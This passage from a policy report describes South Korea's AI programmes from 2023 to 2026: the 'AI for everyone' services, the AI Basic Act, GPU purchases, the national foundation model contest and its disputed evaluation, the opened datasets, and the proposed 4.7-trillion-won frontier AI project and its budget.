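| SK Telecom | A.X K2, Solar Open 2, Motif 3, K-EXAONE 2.0 | Phone calls, text messages, app and web |
| KT | Mi:dm K Pro 2.5, Solar Pro 4, Motif 3 | App, Daum search portal, internet television, partners' shopping and property sites |
| Kakao | Kanana, EXAONE, K-EXAONE 2.0 | KakaoTalk messenger, with phones and home appliances to follow |

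The companies are competing more on convenience than on intelligence. SK Telecom wants people who struggle with apps to be able to ring or text a number, and it is connecting its service to government systems that issue 83 kinds of certificate. Kim Se-ung, a vice-president at Kakao, admitted in September that Korean firms would for now find it hard to beat the American companies' tools on performance alone. 안 (2026), in *'모두의 AI' 하나로 묶일까*, quotes him as saying they would first try to be useful in daily life. Lee Jong-ho had also counted on local knowledge in 2023, but as a first step towards world leadership.

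Naver, the country's largest online platform and the developer of its first hyperscale model, stayed out of the service, which is meant for everyone. Nam reports that the company was worried about the tight schedule, having to use competitors' models and a poor return on its investment, and that it already offers free AI services on its own platforms. The government had dropped Naver from the national AI foundation model project in January.

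For 2026 the state is lending the operators 512 Nvidia B200 GPUs. The highest-ranked consortium gets 256 and the others get 128 each, according to 안 and 정 (2026), in *'모두의 AI' 본게임 시작…SKT·KT·카카오, 생활형 AI로 승부수 [종합]*, although the ministry has not published the ranking. The government has proposed 250 billion won for 2027. About 170 billion of that would go toward renting some 2,000 B200s, 30 billion would be split equally among the consortia, and 50 billion would fund more agents. The ministry expects to allocate the GPU rental money largely based on usage, once it can compare the services around March.

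A ministry official said the 2,000 GPUs could serve 10 million people a day, as 서 (2026) reports in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. That is 5,000 people per GPU. The estimate is more plausible for short conversations than for agents, which may run a model many times to finish one task. Paying by use also gives operators a reason to encourage activity whether or not it helps anyone, so the ministry will need to measure completed tasks as well as traffic.

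The consortia began a closed test on 16 October, according to *SKT·KT·카카오 '모두의 AI' 베타 돌입···전화·검색·카톡으로 승부수* (유, 2026), and will open the services to the public on 15 December, according to *AI services developed under govt.-led project to launch Dec. 15* (The Korea Herald, 2026). Each consortium hopes for 5 million monthly users by the end of the year, about two weeks after the launch. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, has said the services will include agents connected to government systems. But *전화·포털·카톡 'AI비서' 3사 승부… 개인정보·안전성 관건* (최 and 윤, 2026) reports that the first version will be mainly a chatbot and that specialised agents, for tasks such as booking train tickets, will follow in 2027. In late November, NIPA and the operators were still discussing safeguards for personal data. The companies have not shown how they would keep the service free if state support ended.

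### Training people

The plan called for training 65,000 AI specialists and one million citizens by 2027, an average of 13,000 specialists and 200,000 citizens a year. Kim reports that the specialists would come from university programmes, including master's and doctoral courses, and that the citizens would learn how to use hyperscale AI.

There is no public count of progress towards either target. Even with a count, the specialist target would be hard to interpret, because universities were already training AI students and the ministry did not separate them from the additional people the plan would produce. The citizen target could count a person who took a short online lesson the same as one who took a term of evening classes. The interior ministry and NIA trained officials in 2024 to introduce AI services in their own organisations, but public bodies still told the OECD that they lacked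 skilled staff and could not easily compete with private employers for them.

### From guidance to the AI Basic Act

Regulatory work under the plan began with a review of privacy and intellectual property law. Developers needed to know whether they could train a model on web pages that contained people's names, photographs or opinions. The Personal Information Protection Commission answered in July 2024 with non-binding guidelines on how it interprets the law.

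According to the OECD, the commission reasoned that training on such material counts as processing personal data, so the privacy law applies. A developer can rely on a "legitimate interest" instead of asking everyone for consent if it passes three tests. It must have a genuine interest, which can be commercial. The processing must be necessary and proportionate. And the developer's interest must outweigh the rights of the people concerned. Passing the third test usually means reducing the risk of harm to those people, for example by removing duplicate text so that the model is less likely to memorise it.

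This helped companies that collect public web text, but it did not settle the use of private medical records, on which Lee had based much of his case for Korean leadership in medicine. The government gave copyright advice in a 2023 ethics guidebook for generative AI, but there is no sign that the review led to a change in copyright law.

The plan also called for test data to reveal harmful or false output. It is unclear whether developers received a general set, but the counselling project included similar checks. NIPA's testing framework covered bias, ethics and false statements, and the agency wanted several institutions to check the system's accuracy and safety.

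In August 2023, the ministry convened a purely advisory legal working group to consider changes to the law. This is probably the task force the OECD describes, in which large companies, small firms, startups and civil-society groups help design AI rules.

The AI Basic Act, which became law in January 2025 and took effect a year later, introduced binding rules. It requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with AI and to disclose when text, images or sound came from a generative system. Providers of "high-impact" AI, in areas such as health care, energy and public services, must also manage risks and ensure human oversight, and the Act calls for assessments of the effects on people's rights. Models trained with very large amounts of computing face further scrutiny. In 2023 the ministry could only encourage outside testing. Article 30 of the Act now gives it a legal basis and supports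 testing and certification, but does not make them a general condition for selling AI.

The Act applies to several of the services the state has paid for. KT's mental health platform could count as high-impact if it screens people for illness, and so could an agent that handles applications for public benefits. It is less clear how the Act applies to SK Telecom's planned AI, which would telephone shops and public offices on a user's behalf. The user will know that it is a machine, but the Act requires notice only to users, and the person who answers the phone may not count as a user.

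## How later policy moved to buying GPUs and funding selected developers

In 2023 the ministry divided its funding among datasets, research, trials and courses. By 2026 the government was buying thousands of GPUs, lending them to three chosen teams and proposing to become a shareholder in a model developer.

The first two follow-up plans kept the April 2023 plan's broad approach. On 13 September 2023 Lee Jong-ho announced that several ministries would together spend 909 billion won in 2024 to spread AI through welfare, health care, education, culture, industry and public administration. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Promoting Industry Growth through 'Nationwide AI Normalization'*, the ministries hoped to create large-scale demand. The plan also included joint research with universities in the United States, Canada and the EU, and new funding to study false answers and bias. The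 government's April 2024 strategy for AI and chips added targets for smaller models and low-power processors. Korean developers most lacked the use of thousands of GPUs for months at a time, but neither plan focused on providing it.

### The diagnosis of February 2025

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that it said it built with only 2,000 H800s, a slower version of Nvidia's H100 made for China. Many people took this as a sign that a country with little computing power could still compete. Korean officials noticed that DeepSeek's supposedly small stock of chips was about as large as Korea's entire stock of H100s in 2023.

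*AI컴퓨팅 인프라 확충을 통한 국가AI역량 강화방안*, which the national AI committee took up on 20 February, illustrated the problem by comparing two training runs. A foreign company, evidently Meta, trained a model of 405 billion parameters in 54 days on about 16,000 H100s. A Korean company, identified only as "L", needed 120 days to train a model of 32 billion on 512 H100s. Meta used about 14 times as much GPU time and finished in less than half as many days. Developers have few chances to correct mistakes when each attempt takes four months.

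The officials estimated that Korean AI was 1.3 years behind American AI, while Europe was 1.0 years behind and China 0.9. The 2021 survey had also found a Korean lag of 1.3 years. The unchanged lag is weak evidence about the April 2023 plan's effect, because the newer figures date from March 2024, when many of the plan's projects had barely begun.

Industry and academic advisers disagreed about how widely to share new GPUs. One company's chief executive predicted that sharing 10,000 GPUs among ten firms would produce ten DeepSeeks by the end of the year. A professor wanted a single "pursuit team" with exceptional support, and the head of a research institute asked the government to stop dividing money evenly and back the most promising firms. The government drew on both positions, planning to buy 10,000 advanced GPUs and pick a few national teams. It calculated that a developer needed 2,000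 H100s for half a year, so 10,000 could serve ten firms in a year, five at a time.

### Buying the GPUs

In February the government had expected 10,000 H100s to cost about 800 billion won. By April it wanted 1.46 trillion won for whichever advanced chips offered the best value. The government's *국가 AI역량 강화방안 후속조치* proposed that cloud companies buy the GPUs with state money and install them in their own data centres, while NIPA kept ownership. The national teams would use rented GPUs in 2025 and state-owned ones from 2026. Under K-Cloud, the ministry had tried to build up computing and a Korean chip industry together. The new plan put speed first, and officials said only that they might also require bidders to buy some Korean processors.

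The ministry chose three companies in July 2025. According to the OECD's *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026), NHN Cloud's share was 7,656 Nvidia B200 GPUs, Kakao's was 2,424 B200s, and Naver Cloud's was 3,056 of the older H200s. Of these 13,136 GPUs, the government controls 10,456 and the companies keep the rest for their own operations. Universities, research institutes and firms can apply for time on the government's share. The purchase gave Korea more than six times as many advanced GPUs as it had H100s in 2023.

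### Five national teams

The competition for developers began under the working title "World Best LLM", with a first budget of 193.6 billion won. Of this, 157.6 billion was for renting GPUs, 30 billion for data, 5 billion for recruiting researchers from abroad and 1 billion for administration. The state would support up to five teams for at most three years and drop the weakest during that time. Lee Jae Myung became president in June 2025, and his government launched the scheme that month as the national AI foundation model project.

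The goal was a Korean model that performed at least 95 per cent as well as the world's leading models. Those models kept improving, so a team could make rapid progress and still fall further short of the target.

On 4 August 2025 the ministry selected Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, the startup Upstage and NC AI, a recent spin-off from the games company NCSoft. Kakao and KT, which had both been working on large models in 2023, were not among them. The Asia Business Daily's *Five Leading Consortiums, Including Naver and LG, Selected for National AI Foundation* describes quite different plans. Naver wanted to build one model for text, images, sound and video. Upstage planned models of 100 billion to 300 billion parameters. SK Telecom brought in the chipmaker Rebellions and promised to release its models openly.

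The ministry had planned to drop one team after the first evaluation, in January 2026, but it dropped two. NC AI had the lowest score. Naver Cloud, which had built Korea's first hyperscale model, scored well enough to stay, but the ministry ruled that the model it submitted was not independent, because it used an image-processing component from Qwen, a family of models made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The ruling followed from the project's purpose, which was to fund a domestic alternative that did not depend on a foreign model's trained parameters.

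The ministry then changed its rules to fill the vacant fourth place through a new contest, which drew complaints about fairness. The startup Motif Technologies won the place and joined in February.

### The August 2026 evaluation

The second evaluation compared LG's K-EXAONE 2.0, SK Telecom's A.X K2, Upstage's Solar Open 2 and Motif 3. Lee (2026) reports in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI* that the ministry published averages and gaps but no individual team's scores.

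| Part of the evaluation | Maximum | Mean of four teams | Gap between first and last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 22.5 | 4 |
| Expert assessment | 35 | 28.8 | 2.4 |
| User evaluation | 25 | 17.6 | 5 |

A different team came first in each part, and Motif came last overall. Yet on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an outside measure of general ability, Motif 3 scored 47, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG. It ranked tenth in the world and first among models from outside the United States and China. Ryu Je-myung, the second vice-minister, said Motif had shown outstanding technology but done less well on usability and practical application.

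Some critics suspected "benchmaxing", or tuning a model to do well on known tests. 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*, reports that the ministry raised this with Artificial Analysis, which found no sign of systematic memorisation. The suspicion did not affect the scores.

The scoring formula mattered more. The index counted for 25 of the 40 benchmark marks, and NIA's own tests counted for the other 15. Motif complained in its formal objection that its 16-point lead over LG on the index had shrunk to about four marks, as would happen if the ministry divided each index score by four. Motif would then have earned 11.75 marks and Upstage 9.25, a lead of 2.5. The user evaluation had a gap of 5 marks between first and last, so a team could win clearly on the index and still finish at the bottom.

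Motif asked for detailed scores and the reasoning behind the expert marks, and asked whether users had known whose model they were testing. It said it wanted transparency and was not trying to get back into the contest. The ministry replied that all the companies had agreed to the criteria in advance, and that it had raised usability's weight in the expert assessment from 10 to 15 marks because it wanted models people would use. The ministry had withheld the teams' scores to protect the companies from harm, according to Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*.

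Motif had a stronger case on disclosure than on how the marks were weighted. A ministry may reasonably value usefulness, and Motif had accepted the rules. But the project's stated target was 95 per cent of the leading models' performance, while 60 of the 100 marks came from experts' and users' judgements, which outsiders could not check. The ministry promised a decision within 15 days. Its ruling on disclosure is not known, but the result stood, as LG, SK Telecom and Upstage were still the only teams in the contest in October.

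### Opening the teams' data

On 27 August 2026, the day Motif made its objection public, the ministry and NIA announced the release of 29 datasets that the original five teams had built for the first evaluation. The ministry estimated that the datasets held about 1.56 trillion tokens. The law firm Shin & Kim's *「독자 AI 파운데이션 모델」 프로젝트로 확보한 AI 학습용 데이터 29종 본격 개방* (2026) puts the state's contribution at 15 billion won.

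Upstage supplied most of the data, a general training set of 1 trillion tokens. SK Telecom's share included difficult reasoning problems in mathematics, science and law, and about 10,000 prompts for testing whether a model's responses are consistent with Korean law and values. LG filmed more than 50 kinds of housework in 50 Korean homes to train robots.

The developers chose the data they needed for their own models and the state paid for it, whereas the ministry had used surveys to choose its earlier datasets. Each team then had to release at least half its data to the public. Four teams released everything that passed checks for quality, privacy and licensing, while LG released a selection. The released data is free to any Korean national on AI Hub, although some of it can only be used in the secure online zone.

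Shin & Kim calculate that this is enough, in theory, to train a model of 70 to 80 billion parameters. The estimate fits an old rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. Developers now commonly use far more tokens than that, so a newcomer would still need other data to build a competitive model of that size.

### The frontier AI project

Before the third evaluation, the government began to doubt that the contest could produce a world-class model. In August, science minister Bae Kyung-hoon asked whether a competition designed a year and a half earlier still made sense when AI changed every three to six months. Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*, reports that the ministry was reviewing whether to hold the final evaluation. Bae replied that the evaluation would go ahead and that Korea should also pursue frontier AI, meaning models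 as capable as the world's best.

At a press conference on 2 October, Ryu presented a separate frontier AI project worth 4.7 trillion won. About 3.9 trillion won would provide 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs, and 800 billion won would buy training data. The state would take equity, possibly in a company set up for the purpose, so the public could share in any returns. Private participants would have to match the state's investment, as Nam (2026) reports in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*.

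The ministry wants to buy about 1 trillion tokens of high-quality data with its 800 billion won, according to 서. That price is roughly 80 times what the state paid per token for the 29 datasets. It makes sense only for much scarcer material, such as licensed works or problems written by specialists.

Ryu said the companies in the foundation model project had told the ministry that competing at the frontier would require pooling resources. He and Bae both said the competition changed when the American company Anthropic previewed its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. Bae told the National Assembly that Korea needed a frontier model to respond to cybersecurity threats and work on unsolved problems. He also wanted to keep the existing project because many businesses need a cheap, fast, secure or specialised model more than they need the most capable one.

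In *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026), Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubted that the two tracks would stay separate. He argued that once a Korean frontier model existed, companies and public bodies would probably choose it over the national foundation model. In the same source, Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wanted the government to define its goal and timetable first, because the frontier will have moved by next year. Choi also wanted it to avoid paying twice for data. Bae's argument about cost partly addresses Lee Seong-yeob's objection, because a hospital or factory may not want to run a giant model for routine work. But developers can often make small models from a large one, so a successful frontier project could eventually supply the cheaper models too.

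The ministry now expects to choose the two finalists in February 2027, a month before the frontier project is due to start. Each finalist was to have 1,000 GPUs throughout 2027. The finalists may now join the frontier project or adapt their models for particular industries. Ryu acknowledged that the contest had stigmatised the companies it eliminated.

Opposition lawmakers wanted to know how the government had settled on such a large sum. At the Assembly's audit on 6 October, Park Jeong-ha asked for the meeting records. Bae said he had proposed the project himself and discussed it with the president's office and the finance authorities, but that it was still at the idea stage and some minutes were not ready, according to 서 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제*.

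### The budget vote and the search for customers

In his November budget speech, President Lee still promised 4.7 trillion won for a Korean model, alongside 21.3 trillion for AI, chips and data centres (Stan, 2026, *'We will invest 21.3 trillion won'*). On 2 December the National Assembly passed a 2027 budget of 825 trillion won by 181 votes to 34, with 36 abstentions. Members added 4.1 trillion won overall to the government's proposal (박, 2026, *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과*).

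It is not clear how much of this the frontier project will receive. The September proposal had 3.85 trillion won for GPUs and 800 billion for data, or 4.65 trillion in total, which explains why some accounts say 4.6 trillion and others 4.7. The final research budget contains 4.0 trillion won for all AI, according to *내년 정부 연구개발(R&D) 예산, 39조4000억 확정* (정, 2026), so at least part of the frontier money must come from elsewhere. One possible source is the new Future Fund, which will spend surplus tax revenue from the chip industry. The government listed AI among the fund's purposes, according to *AI·청년·지방·인재에 45.4조* (김, 2026). The parties cut the fund's projects for 2027 from 45.4 trillion to 39 trillion won, which could affect the frontier project if it depends on the fund.

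The ministry had promised to publish an outline of the call for applicants by the end of October, but it is uncertain whether it has done so. In October it had not yet decided the project's structure, its lead companies or the role of startups.

Companies have also asked the government to create demand. During consultations for the February 2025 plan, the head of an industry association called for this as an incentive to invest in the national computing centre. Officials promised to promote the best Korean models in public bodies and to advise agencies planning large IT projects about these models, but they did not require agencies to buy them. The subsidy for "AI for everyone" comes closer to guaranteeing a market, since at least half of the AI in that service must be Korean.

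### Comparing the sums

| Measure | Sum (won) | What the state provides | Multiple of the 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 plan | 390.1 billion | Data, research, services and training | 1 |
| September 2023 plan, for 2024 | 909 billion | AI services across several ministries | 2.3 |
| GPU purchase, 2025 | 1.46 trillion | Hardware, mostly for state-led projects | 3.7 |
| First budget for national teams, 2025 | 193.6 billion | Rented GPUs, data and recruitment | 0.5 |
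| GPUs for three teams, second half of 2026 | About 120 billion | Use of GPUs for six months | 0.3 |
| Frontier AI project, proposed for 2027 | 4.7 trillion | Equity, in the form of GPUs and data | 12 |

Renting GPUs for three teams for six months would cost an estimated 120 billion won, or 40 billion per team, nearly a third as much as the whole 2023 plan. If the teams use GPUs the state already owns, as officials planned, much of that cost is already counted in the 1.46 trillion won. The estimate suggests that the ministry was offering "about 1,000" B200s to each team, not 1,000 for all three to share. The 2027 budget proposal for "AI for everyone" allows at most 250 billion won for renting about 2,000 B200s for a year. Even at that rate, 40 billion won would rent about 640 B200s for half a year, nearly twice the roughly 333 each team would get from a shared 1,000.

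The twelvefold figure compares different kinds of spending. A course or subsidised trial ends when the money runs out, whereas GPUs last several years and shares may pay something back or become worthless. The 2023 money went to many activities besides building models, and some of it was probably budgeted before the plan. The frontier sum excludes the private money that participants must add.

Twelve times the money will not buy twelve times as many GPUs, because the frontier budget works out to 385 million won per GPU, compared with about 111 million in the 2025 purchase. The newer chips are much faster, though, and both prices probably include servers and other equipment. Foreign companies have also been buying GPUs. Even the 13,136 GPUs in the 2025 purchase were fewer than a tenth of the number of H100s that Meta had in 2023.
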